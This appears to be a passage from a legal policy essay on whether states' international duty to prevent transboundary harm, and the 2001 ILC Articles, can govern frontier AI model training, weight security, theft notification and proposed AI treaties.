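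Article 6 also applies to activities already under way before the rules existed. The government must review them, but it can give developers time to comply and let them continue in the meantime, so developers would not have to switch off today's models. In case D, a review would have no effect on weights that are already online.

"Major change" is harder to apply. The Commission's examples include adding production capacity and re-routing a motorway. An AI developer might give a model new tools, train it further and let hundreds of copies work together, all within a month. Treating all of these as major changes would take up most of the regulator's time, but if none counted, the licence would soon describe a model no longer in use. The Commission's general criterion, that a change counts if it may increase the risk or alter its nature, is more useful than its examples. A government could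 apply it by requiring developers to seek authorisation again when tests reveal a new dangerous ability, or before they first connect a model to the internet.

### Assessing a model that doesn't exist yet

Article 7 requires the state to base its decision on an assessment of the harm the activity might do in other countries. Normally the developer would write the assessment, an authority chosen by the government would check it, and the government would be responsible for the authority's conclusions. Britain's AISI has the necessary skills, but most governments have no such body.

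The Commission mentions some outward signs that an activity may need an assessment, such as its source of energy and its distance from the border, but these do not help identify a dangerous model. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because the assessment must come before the activity, and before a training run there is no model to test. Developers can extrapolate from earlier models, but some abilities emerge only after release, so the first assessment of a model's abilities would be partly guesswork. The assessment of security could be much firmer, since the developer already knows where it will store the weights and who will have access to them.

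The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) is the best source on how courts apply the duty. It decided Costa Rica's complaint that Nicaragua was dredging the San Juan River, on their shared border, and Nicaragua's complaint that Costa Rica was building a road beside it. According to the Court, a state must first find out whether its project carries a risk of significant harm abroad. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the country at risk, where that is necessary to decide on precautions.

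Nicaragua won on the dredging because its own earlier study and the experts on both sides had concluded that the work would not significantly affect the flow of the river's Costa Rican branch. The Court therefore found no risk, and so no duty to assess, notify or consult. Costa Rica lost on the road, which was nearly 160 kilometres long and in places ran within five metres of the river. It said it had made a preliminary assessment but gave the Court no evidence of one. It also pleaded an emergency, because Nicaragua had occupied disputed territory nearby. The Court was not convinced that building a road over several years was a response to an emergency, and it held that an exemption in Costa Rican law made no difference. The studies Costa Rica did carry out came too late, since they examined the effects of stretches it had already built.

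A host state might also plead an emergency, arguing that its developers were racing those in a rival country and had no time for assessments. The Court left open whether a genuine emergency can excuse a state, but a race that has gone on for years, like Costa Rica's road project, does not look like one. A safety report that a developer writes after training would come too late to assess the risks of training in advance, but it could still do so for the release.

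The dredging decision is less helpful. *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard* objected that the Court had reasoned differently about the two projects and that Nicaragua should also have carried out an assessment and consulted. Costa Rica had chosen Dugard, so the opinion is not neutral, but the objection matters for AI. If experts can establish years later that a project was never risky, a government that would rather not know the risks has a reason to skip the assessment.

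In *Pulp Mills*, the Court found that general international law doesn't specify what an assessment must contain, so each state decides. But the Court also said that monitoring must continue, where necessary, throughout the life of a project. For AI this probably means assessing a model before training, again before the developer's staff start using it, and again before release.

### Notifying 192 governments

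If the assessment shows a risk, article 8 requires the host state to notify every state at risk and share the technical information behind the assessment. It must then wait up to six months for replies before deciding whether to authorize the activity. Under article 9, it must also consult any of those states that asks, within an agreed period.

For a paper mill on a border river, this means writing to one government. Thieves with stolen weights can attack computers in any country, and a pandemic can reach any population, so all 192 other members of the United Nations are states likely to be affected. The Articles don't rule out such a long list. The Commission expected most activities to concern only a few states, but it suggested sharing information through international organisations when it might affect many states. No existing organisation has an obvious mandate to do this for AI. A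 public register could carry much of the information, and it would help with article 13, which requires states to inform the people at risk and find out their views. If everyone in the world is at risk, finding out their views can mean little more than inviting comments.

None of the 192 other states has a veto. If the consultations fail, the host state may go ahead with the activity, as long as it takes the other states' interests into account. The Commission thought this a fair balance because the activities are lawful and usually important to the host's economy. This is tolerable when the danger is a polluted river, but much less so in case B, where other countries would have to accept some risk of a pandemic on the judgement of a government they did not elect.

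In practice, though, the waiting period gives every state considerable power to delay. With 192 recipients, at least one will probably take the full six months. A government with its own AI developers would have an obvious motive to do so, and only its duty to act in good faith would stop it.

Article 11 also lets a state that has received no notification demand one if it documents reasonable grounds for thinking itself at risk, as Australia could easily have done after the Medicare breach. If the host state refuses, the other state can insist on consultations. During the consultations, it can ask the host to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. The article doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, and the host will think the decision is its own.

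### Whose benefits count?

The consultations are supposed to reach an "equitable balance of interests". Article 10 lists factors to weigh, including the degree of risk, the means of preventing or repairing the harm, the importance of the activity to the host state, who will pay for prevention, and whether the developer could do the work in another way.

The last of these factors works well for AI. In case D, a foreign government could propose that the developer let outside researchers study the model on its own servers instead of publishing the weights. That would preserve many of the scientific benefits, though not those of letting anyone run and modify the model. In case C, it could propose tests on machines not connected to any outside network. The Commission gives the comparable example of a factory replacing one chemical with another.

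The economic factors are harder to apply to AI. Under Article 10, states weigh the activity's advantages "for the State of origin" against the potential harm to the other state, but people all over the world use AI models. The article's list of factors isn't exhaustive, so a host state could also count the benefits to a foreign hospital that uses its developer's model. The Commission adds that prevention shouldn't cost so much that the activity stops being viable. Better locks and access controls would rarely cost that much, but defences against a major intelligence service might. States at risk can offer to pay for extra protection, in which case the host should accept more expensive measures, though it would be strange for a poor country to subsidise the security of one of the world's most valuable companies.

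Under Article 10, states are also to consider the standards that the complaining state applies to similar activities. Most countries have no frontier developers, so they have no standards to compare. The United States and China both have leading developers, and each could cite the other's lax rules as a reason to do little.

Judge Geoffrey Palmer weighed similar factors in 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. In the dissent, which the United Nations reprints, Palmer compared the size and probability of the harm with the usefulness of the tests and the burden of averting the risk. Palmer considered that burden low because it consisted of a verifiable assessment. The burden would be similarly low for AI if the dispute were only about testing a model and checking its security. Palmer also thought that further nuclear tests could add little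 after so many earlier ones, but no AI developer would accept that its next model could add little.

### What the host state may keep secret

A full assessment meant to prevent the theft of a developer's model weights would list the weak points in their security. The recipients would include governments whose intelligence services are among those most likely to steal the weights, so sending the assessment to all of them could lead to a theft.

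Article 14 lets the host state withhold information that is vital to its national security or would reveal industrial secrets. The state must still provide as much as it can, including a general description of the risk and of the harm that other states may face. For many purposes this would be enough. A foreign health ministry preparing for attacks needs to know what the model can do to hospital computers and roughly when others may have a similar model, but it does not need a plan of the developer's network.

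The secrecy exception prevents other states from checking whether the security is adequate. They would have to rely on the host state's assurance, which may in turn have relied on the developer's. The Articles give nobody the power to review a claim of secrecy, and international judges have been tolerant of such claims. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to produce orders that the Court had requested, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. An independent inspector trusted by both sides could examine the security and report only whether it met an agreed standard, but the Articles don't require states to appoint one.

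### Licensing one training run

Suppose a government follows the Articles exactly, and a developer asks it for permission for a three-month training run. The government's experts need two months to check the assessment, and the consultations last three. These periods are invented, but article 8 does set a six-month limit for replies.

| Date | Step | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year 1 | The developer applies and submits its assessment | 6, 7 |
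| 1 March | The government finds a risk and notifies 192 states | 7, 8 |
| 1 September | The last replies arrive, and several states ask for consultations | 8, 9 |
| 1 December | The consultations end without agreement; the government grants a licence with security conditions, and training starts | 6, 9, 10 |
| 1 March, year 2 | Training ends; tests show that the model is far better at hacking than anyone expected, so the government treats its use as a major change and notifies everyone again | 6, 8, 12 |
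| 1 September | The last replies arrive, and the government can decide whether the developer's staff may use the model | 6, 8 |

If no licence were required, the developer would have finished training by 1 April of the first year. The licensing process delays use of the model until September of the second year, even if nobody asks for more consultations. At AISI's estimated doubling rate, leading models elsewhere could handle cyber tasks about five times as long by the time this one began training, and about nineteen times as long by the time anyone could use it, so the original assessment would be badly out of date. A developer that could choose its country would probably have moved to one with no such rules, and the risk would have moved too.

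Without breaking the Articles, the government could save most of this time by notifying the other states once about a whole programme, covering every model up to a stated level of ability and under stated security. Later training runs within those limits would arguably not be major changes, so they would not need a new notification. Only a surprise like the one in March of the second year would restart the waiting period.

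Even then, the delay would protect other states only from the use of the model. Its weights would already exist, and someone could steal them while the government waited for replies. The first licence therefore has to include security conditions strict enough for a model that turns out more dangerous than its developer predicted.

### When a copy gets out

Articles 16 and 17 fit AI better than the rest because they don't depend on a long negotiation. The host state must prepare emergency plans, together with the states at risk where appropriate. It must also notify those states of any emergency "without delay", which the Commission defines as immediately after the host state learns of it.

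In case A, an emergency plan can set out who calls whom, which software needs fixing first, and how cloud companies should look for the stolen model on the chips they rent out. It can't include getting the weights back. If the notification went to every government, it would probably become public within hours, which might alert the thief but would also alert the hospitals.

The host state might want to keep quiet about the theft for security reasons. The Commission describes the secrecy exception in article 14 as applying to the information duties in articles 8, 12 and 13, and doesn't mention article 17. The exception's wording is more general, so the state could still try to rely on it, probably to withhold details of how the thief got in, but it would struggle to justify complete silence.

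The weak point of article 17 is that a government can't pass on what its developers haven't told it. OpenAI took nearly three months to discover the Australian breach and report it to Australia. If the American government didn't know about the breach, it had nothing to pass on, and any complaint would have to be that it had failed to make companies report. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state government, but it counted the theft of weights only if someone died or was injured as a result. Under that kind of definition, the weights of a developer's best model could be stolen without the developer having to report a critical incident. To comply with article 17, a host state would have to require developers to report the theft itself.

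Two other duties would continue after the emergency. Article 12 requires states to keep exchanging information after an activity has ended if it leaves something dangerous behind. The Commission's example is nuclear waste, and stolen or published model weights are a reasonable parallel. Article 15 requires the host state to give foreign victims the same access to its courts as its own citizens have, which would work for AI without adjustment.

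### Can a state break the duty before anyone is hurt?

A state at risk would want to complain before the theft, while better security could still prevent it. The host state could reply that a state has not failed to prevent harm until harm occurs. Its best authority is *Bosnia v. Serbia*, in which the Court said that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place.

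The 2015 river judgment supports each side on a different duty. The International Court of Justice found unanimously that Costa Rica broke international law by not carrying out an assessment for its road, even without proof of significant harm. Nicaragua also argued that Costa Rica had broken the underlying duty not to cause such harm. The Court dismissed that claim because Nicaragua had not proved that sediment from the road did significant damage, although even Costa Rica estimated that about 75,000 tonnes were entering the river each year.

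The International Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*. According to an overview of the case, Uruguay broke a treaty by issuing the first environmental permits for two mills without informing the joint river commission. The Court found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had lacked due diligence "or" that the mill in operation had harmed the river. The "or" suggests that a lack of diligence might have been a breach even without harm, though a single word is weak evidence for this. The duty to inform came from the treaty, so the road case is the better precedent for AI.

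The 2025 climate opinion goes further: in the version the United Nations circulated, the Court says that the duty of prevention applies even where nobody has yet suffered harm, and that causing damage is not a requirement for responsibility "as such". That makes it hard to dismiss a claim only because no harm followed. A host state could still dispute how far the passage extends, because the opinion concerns the environment and climate change was already doing damage. But if the duty covers AI at all, the better view is that a government breaches it by leaving dangerous model weights badly guarded, even if nobody has stolen them.

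Winning such a case might not change much. In 2015, the Court held that declaring Costa Rica in breach was a sufficient remedy for its failure to do an assessment, and refused to order compensation or restoration of the site. It also declined to rule on whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because that question arises only after an assessment has been done. A state that neither assesses nor notifies may therefore be found in breach only of the duty to assess.

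Litigation is also slow. Argentina asked the Court in May 2006 to halt work on the Uruguayan mills, and the Court refused that July. One mill opened in November 2007, and the judgment came in April 2010. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a case of that length ended. The United States also withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so no country could sue it there without its consent.

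### Is a poor fit a reason to drop the duty?

A supporter of the duty could answer many of these difficulties by arguing that due diligence adapts to circumstances. If six months is too long or a full technical file is too dangerous to send, the host state would still owe other measures that suit AI better.

There is good authority for adapting the duties to new circumstances. The International Law Commission says the standard of care may change with time, and the Court adapted the duty to climate change instead of abandoning it. The customary duties are also less strict than the Articles. The steps the Court set out in 2015 include no deadline for replies and require consultation only where it is necessary to choose precautions. The six-month wait, which causes the most difficulty in the licensing example, comes from the Articles, which are not binding.

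Because the duty of diligence is so flexible, it gives governments little guidance in advance. A host state could describe almost any programme as diligent, and other states would struggle to prove otherwise without seeing the evidence. The Court gave some guidance in its climate opinion, accepting that non-binding standards and recommended technical practices can inform what diligence requires, and expecting states to use readily available technology against a known risk. A government that let a developer store dangerous model weights without ordinary access controls would fail that test. For more ambitious measures, the closest thing to a standard is often the developers' own safety frameworks, but companies shouldn't decide how much care their governments owe to foreigners.

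The reply also can't show that the duty covers AI. A sceptic could even treat the poor fit as evidence that it doesn't. Lawyers interpret a text as a whole, and the 2001 Articles' many references to sites, borders and neighbours suggest that the Commission wasn't writing about software. That is a fair point about the Articles, but a limited one, because they were also meant for ultrahazardous activities such as nuclear power, which can harm more than neighbouring states. Fallout from Chernobyl reached most of Europe. The point is much weaker against the customary rule, which never depended on the Commission's procedures. To argue that the customary rule doesn't cover AI, the sceptic would have to return to the shortage of state practice.

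## What other hazards suggest about the need for a new treaty

When governments find a general duty too vague for a particular danger, they can write a treaty about it. They did so for stolen plutonium, falling satellites and genetically modified organisms, although the no-harm rule arguably already covered much of the harm these could cause. Comparing each treaty with the no-harm rule shows roughly what the rule could not do by itself, and most of those gaps would matter for frontier AI too.

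### Nuclear material and thieves

Stored plutonium raises much the same legal difficulty as model weights on a server. A large part of the danger is what a thief might do with it, but the International Law Commission seems to have had accidents in mind when it wrote the 2001 Articles. The general duty to prevent harm also does not specify how secure the storage must be, who inspects it, or whom the owner must tell if material goes missing.

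The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in March 1980 and came into force in February 1987, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)*. The convention set levels of protection only for material in international transport, so a government could leave plutonium unguarded in domestic storage without breaking those rules.

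States closed that gap with an amendment in July 2005, which the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005) prints in full. Each party must now protect civil nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage, pass laws to do so and appoint a regulator. It must also apply twelve principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Most of them would make sense for model weights too. For example, the regulator should be independent of any body that promotes the industry, a thief should have to get through several layers of protection, and more dangerous or attractive material should be better protected.

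The amendment also requires a state to tell others "as soon as possible" about a theft or a credible threat of one. Under the 2001 Articles, an injured state in case A would have to argue that a theft of weights counts as an emergency.

Some of this would not work for AI. The nuclear convention provides for recovering and returning stolen material, and weighing the stock reveals missing plutonium. Neither helps when a thief copies a model and leaves the original in place. The convention also excludes material used for military purposes. A similar exclusion in an AI treaty would leave a large gap if a developer supplied the same model to civilian customers and a defence ministry.

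The convention has no inspectors either. Responsibility for protection "rests entirely" with the state concerned, which need not hand over information that would endanger its security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does carry out inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but these check that governments do not divert material to weapons. Even so, the convention and its amendment are the only binding international undertakings on physically protecting civil nuclear material, according to an IAEA notice in Energy Jobline's *Marking a Milestone* (2025).

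### Who pays for a falling satellite

The no-harm rule requires care, so it gives no clear right to compensation when a satellite falls on a farm even though everyone was careful. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made launching states liable for damage, but it did not specify the basis of liability or whether a state could escape it, according to *Outer Space Liability for Damages*. States answered both questions in the 1972 *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* (the Liability Convention), after a decade of debate and negotiation, according to *The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*.

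Under article II, the launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. In orbit, where the victim has also chosen to take part in a risky activity, it pays only if it was at fault. A state can reduce its absolute liability by proving that the claimant was grossly negligent or meant to cause the damage. There is no such exception for the acts of outsiders. If hackers took over a satellite and crashed it into a city, the launching state would apparently still have to pay. An equivalent rule for AI would end the argument in case A about the thief's free choice, at least for compensation.

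The definition of a launching state would also be useful. It covers a state that launches an object, one that procures the launch, and one whose territory or facility is used for it. A victim can claim full compensation from any of these states, which then divide the cost among themselves. An AI treaty could treat the developer's home state and the state that hosts its data centre in the same way, though a small host state would object, as developing countries did after Bhopal.

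States have rarely used the convention. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, relying partly on the convention, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability. If talks had failed, either state could have asked for a three-member claims commission, but its award would have been binding only if both had accepted that in advance.

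Absolute liability for damage from falling space objects was fairly easy for states to accept in 1972 because governments did nearly all the launching, accidents were rare, and the owner of a fallen satellite was usually obvious. An attack using stolen AI model weights might leave no sign of which model the thief had used, and if AI helped cause a pandemic, nobody could pay for the damage.

### Modified organisms

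The no-harm rule deals mainly with harm that crosses a border without anyone on the other side requesting its source, but modified seeds mostly cross borders as ordered imports. The rule also gives little guidance on what a government may do while scientists disagree about the danger. The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) addresses both problems. Before the first shipment of a living modified organism for release into the environment, the exporting side must notify the importing state, which has 270 days to decide. Silence does not count as consent, and the importing state may refuse even if the science is incomplete. Under the 2001 Articles, by contrast, the states at risk can only be consulted.

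The protocol's rules on escaped organisms are closer to what cases A and C need. A state must take appropriate measures to prevent unintentional movements across borders. If it knows of a release that is likely to have significant adverse effects in another country, it must tell that country at once. The notice should describe the organism's relevant traits, the circumstances and estimated date of the release, and any known countermeasures. After the theft of a model, the government of the hospital's country would want roughly the same information, with the model's abilities in place of the organism's traits.

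The negotiators could not agree on liability, so they postponed it, aiming to finish within four years of the parties' first meeting in 2004, but the work took six. The resulting Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol (2011) is modest. It requires operators to report, evaluate and respond to damage to biological diversity, but leaves compensation for people and property to each country's own law. It also does not change the responsibility of states. It came into force in March 2018 and had 41 parties when the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity published its factsheet. The United States, which grows more genetically modified crops than any other country, has joined neither protocol.

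| Hazard | What the general rule left open | What the treaty added | What would not work for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Whether care includes stopping thieves, and how much protection is enough | Duties to guard against theft and report it | Recovering what the thief took |
| Space objects | Who pays when everybody was careful | Absolute liability for damage on the ground | Easy proof of whose object did the damage |
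| Living modified organisms | What a state may do before the science is settled | Consent before import, and notice of escapes | Control at the border, since anyone can download a file |

### What an AI treaty would have to settle

Nuclear law can define the material it covers by isotope and weight. The convention's annex, for example, places two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium in the top category of protection. AI has no comparable scale, and most proposals use the amount of computing used to train a model. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva security institute GCSP, reports that South Korean and Chinese rules both use a reference point near 10²⁶ operations. It recommends a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, combined with a test of what the model can do.

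A fixed computing threshold would become outdated. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every year. After eleven years, roughly the time the nuclear amendment took to come into force, a developer could reach an ability that once required 10²⁶ operations with about 5 × 10²², or one two-thousandth as many. The treaty therefore needs a body that can change the threshold without another round of ratifications. The treaty could also copy the Cartagena Protocol, which defines the organisms it covers by how people made them, not by how dangerous they are, and lets the parties exempt harmless ones later.

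The type of harm a treaty covers matters just as much. The Liability Convention covers death, injury, impaired health and loss of property, while the biosafety supplement covers damage to biological diversity. An AI treaty could cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of essential services, even when no equipment is damaged, as when a ransomware attack locks a hospital's records. GCSP's list of shared concerns also includes mass persuasion and manipulation. Covering those would raise the problem of free speech again, and governments might never agree on how to treat propaganda, even if they could agree on pathogens.

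The nuclear amendment suggests that an AI treaty could state the security duty and leave the details to a separate document. The amendment's preamble refers to international recommendations on physical protection, which experts update from time to time. An AI treaty would need a similar document, because a general duty alone would be nearly as vague as the no-harm rule. The RAND study that described 38 ways of gaining access to model weights also proposed five levels of security, which could serve as a first draft.

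Published weights have no nuclear equivalent, because nobody distributes plutonium freely. The biosafety rules are a better model, but requiring each importing state's consent could not work for a file that becomes available everywhere at once, because every government could then veto every release. The duty to try to observe an organism for a suitable period before using it is more workable. For case D, this could mean that a developer first gives outside researchers supervised access and publishes the weights only if the researchers find nothing alarming. A model no more capable than those already available could be exempt from the observation period.

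Inspectors cannot verify that nobody has copied a file. They can count chips, visit data centres, and check who has access to the weights and whether a developer keeps proper logs. But the inspectors may work for a government that wants to steal the model. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement, the proposed answer is logged and supervised access, with inspectors reading the data at the developer's own secure site. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.)

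Liability is probably the hardest of these subjects to agree on, though it would also be the easiest to postpone. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) looks at nuclear power, vaccines, finance and the environment for ways to fill such gaps when harm crosses borders. These include strict liability, directing all claims to one party, and compensation funds that spread the cost. Tran doubts that states in an AI race would agree to any of them, and does not propose a particular scheme. Using public money is also open to objection. Governments share the cost of vaccine injuries because vaccination benefits everybody, but it is less obvious why taxpayers should underwrite a private developer's risk.

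The biosafety negotiators were probably right not to delay the rest of the protocol over liability. As a result, though, the rules on damage did not come into force until just over 18 years after the protocol was adopted.

### An interpretation, a short protocol or a full treaty

The quickest option would be an agreed interpretation, in which governments declare that their existing duties of care cover frontier AI and explain what those duties require. Lawyers have tried something similar for cyber operations. During the COVID-19 pandemic Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, helped to form the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers. Koh explained that official efforts "were all stalemated". The group's statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations each carry more than 100 signatures, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human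 rights in the age of AI*. The third statement, on elections, was deliberately limited to "a short list of consensus protections", according to its introduction on the website Just Security. The group also plans to address AI.

Experts' signatures are not state practice, though, and even a declaration by governments would have limited force. The parties to a treaty can agree on a binding interpretation of it, but the no-harm rule is customary law and the 2001 Articles are not a treaty. A declaration could therefore only be evidence of what its signatories accept as law, and a government that denies having a general duty of due diligence would not sign.

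A short protocol could settle the main legal doubt by having the parties agree that developing, storing or publishing a covered model is an activity that risks significant harm to other states, however that harm comes about. The last clause would remove the requirement of physical consequences. The protocol could also provide that theft by an outsider does not excuse a state that failed to require reasonable security.

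A new treaty on frontier AI would have to be free-standing, since there is no convention to attach it to. It would also need its own procedures, because applying the 2001 Articles to AI would bring in the six-month wait and the notices to 192 governments.

States can adopt a short treaty very quickly after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it came into force that October. A protocol on reporting stolen weights and escaped models would be similar in scope. But the break-ins of 2026 did far less damage than Chernobyl, so they may not create the same urgency.

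A full treaty could set thresholds, create an inspectorate and decide who pays. How long it takes to come into force depends partly on how many ratifications it needs. The Liability Convention needed five and came into force within six months of opening for signature. The nuclear amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties to the convention it amended. It came into force in May 2016, when 50 of those parties had still not joined, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*.

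Since few countries host frontier developers, an AI treaty could take effect with only a handful of ratifications, as long as they included the United States and China. But requiring particular states to ratify lets any one of them block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot come into force until 44 named states ratify it, and some never have.

| | Agreed interpretation | Short protocol | Full treaty |
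|---|---|---|---|
| Covers harm through computers | For governments that endorse it | Yes | Yes |
| Sets security standards | Only by reference | Only by reference | Yes |
| Provides inspections | No | Probably not | Possible |
| Decides who pays | No | No | Possible |
| Likely time | Months to a few years | Months after a shock, otherwise years | Often a decade |

### The proposals of 2024 to 2026

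MIRI's proposal is the most drastic. Parties would agree not to train models above a set threshold or permit anyone in their jurisdiction to do so. Developers training smaller models above a second, lower threshold would have to report their code, data and estimated compute to a monitoring body, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Members of an executive council could veto the monitoring body's decisions.

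*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, acknowledges that many of its numbers are guesses. It suggests that negotiators might leave such details out of the treaty text, as the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the details of nuclear inspections.

The duty in MIRI's proposed agreement not to permit dangerous training resembles the no-harm rule, because it makes each state responsible for private companies on its territory. But it sets a fixed limit instead of requiring reasonable care, so a government that allowed a forbidden training run would breach the agreement even if the developer had excellent security. This avoids arguments about diligence, but governments would have to give up far more than they would under a duty to secure model weights.

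*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a less severe measure, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Development above a compute threshold could go ahead, subject to audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable. Information security audits would address cases A and B directly, whereas a limit on training addresses them only by preventing some models from existing. But American and Chinese institutes would have to agree on what risk is unacceptable, or one could stop the other country's developers.

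In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to monitor and harmonise national regulation, and a Secure Chips Agreement to limit the spread of advanced chips, which are easier to count than model weights. Limiting chips could make it harder for a thief to run a stolen model, though less so if rented chips remain easy to get. Belfield also suggests a partnership of allies led by the United States, which China would be unlikely to welcome.

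Two other proposals are closer to a framework convention, a broad treaty that states later fill in with more detailed agreements. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer a hybrid with a wide scope but specific obligations on issues where states already converge. Reporting stolen model weights might well be one such obligation. Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, want tiered obligations, annexes for particular sectors and a Global AI Observatory.

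None of these treaties would depend on the no-harm rule, because a state's obligations would come from its consent to the treaty. That is an advantage while the rule's scope is in doubt. But the treaties would not help a victim with a claim against a state that never joined, so the no-harm rule would still matter in those cases.

Demand for rules has also spread beyond specialists. More than 300 prominent people, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, have signed the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, a call for international limits on unacceptable AI risks. Under its roadmap, global forums would endorse such limits by 2026 and negotiations on a binding treaty would follow, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*.

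In September 2026, the international lawyers Koh and Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that warnings from AI companies' own leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Both have worked on applying existing law to new technology. Koh helped start the Oxford Process, and Walton used the no-harm rule in a 2017 article on transboundary torts to argue that states should pay for cyberattacks. The efforts they call for could include a new treaty, but the urgency counts against waiting for one, given how long the nuclear and biosafety agreements took.

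Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their argument does not require a prior legal duty, because each country would hold back out of self-interest.

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as people usually assume, depends on the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose instead that each country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both at 2 and holding back alone at 1. Each then does best by holding back if the other holds back and by racing if the other races. If racing alone were worth 5, perhaps because the winner expected lasting military superiority, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement over which game describes the race is therefore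 largely about whether a country could win without losing control of what it had built.

Even with the more favorable numbers, each side has to know what the other is doing. The second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that they can verify, report and have independently audited. If that is true, a treaty could let each country check what the other is doing, which the no-harm rule can't do because it gives neither country a right to inspect the other's laboratories.

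### The treaty that already exists

The United States, Britain and the European Union have already signed a binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, as Roth reported in *US, EU, UK, and others sign legally enforceable AI treaty*. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It obliges parties to assess and manage the risks AI systems pose to these, and sets out principles such as transparency, accountability and reliability.

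The convention would help little in cases A to D. It contains no specific duty to guard model weights or to warn other states of a theft. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. A party can either apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take other suitable measures.

The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception is the most useful part for case C, since a test in which a model breaks into a foreign hospital could interfere with human rights. But the foreign government would still have to show that the host state had failed to manage the risk. The convention also has no court to decide the matter, and China took no part in negotiating it.

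### Would asking for a treaty concede a gap?

Some lawyers think new rules are mostly unnecessary. A post on Just Security argues that international rules are generally flexible enough for new technology, and that lawyers should interpret them in light of social change. Another Just Security post says states arguably must already exercise care when they allow others to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. On this view, campaigning for a treaty could be harmful. If Australia demands a treaty requiring the United States to supervise its developers, the American government can reply that no such obligation exists yet. If the negotiations then fail, a court might conclude that states considered the duty and rejected it.

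Drafting can reduce this danger. The nuclear amendment provides that nothing in the convention affects states' other obligations under international law, and Article 11 of the biosafety supplement preserves the general rules on state responsibility. An AI treaty could include a similar clause, and governments could state at the start of negotiations that they were adding detail to a duty they already had. The International Court of Justice gave this position some support in its 2025 climate opinion, when it rejected the argument that the climate treaties had displaced the customary duty to prevent environmental harm. The opening statement matters more than the clause, because the clause has no effect if negotiations collapse before there is a text.

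Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing duty restrains almost no one. Ullah and Sohail consider fragmented governance insufficient and want enforceable rules. Events in 2026 partly support them. After the Medicare breach, Australia publicly complained about OpenAI, not the United States. A lawyer also could not tell a developer precisely what the no-harm rule requires in its server room.

A treaty does not automatically solve this problem either. The nuclear principles mostly say "should", and they apply only as far as is reasonable and practicable. They are useful because a regulator has to turn them into licence conditions and check that operators comply. An agreed interpretation that referred to a detailed security standard might therefore restrain developers more than a treaty of general promises, provided governments adopted the standard in their own law.

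Timing is another reason to do both. A Just Security post on cross-border AI harms accepts that broad conventions are the long-term answer, but proposes arrangements that regulators could activate within months. In case A, governments could agree on whom to contact if weights are stolen long before they agreed on inspections.

### The United States, China and the European Union

In June 2026 the American government effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. An executive order the same month directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rejected mandatory licensing, as GCSP notes, so it falls short of the prior authorisation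 in article 6 of the 2001 Articles.

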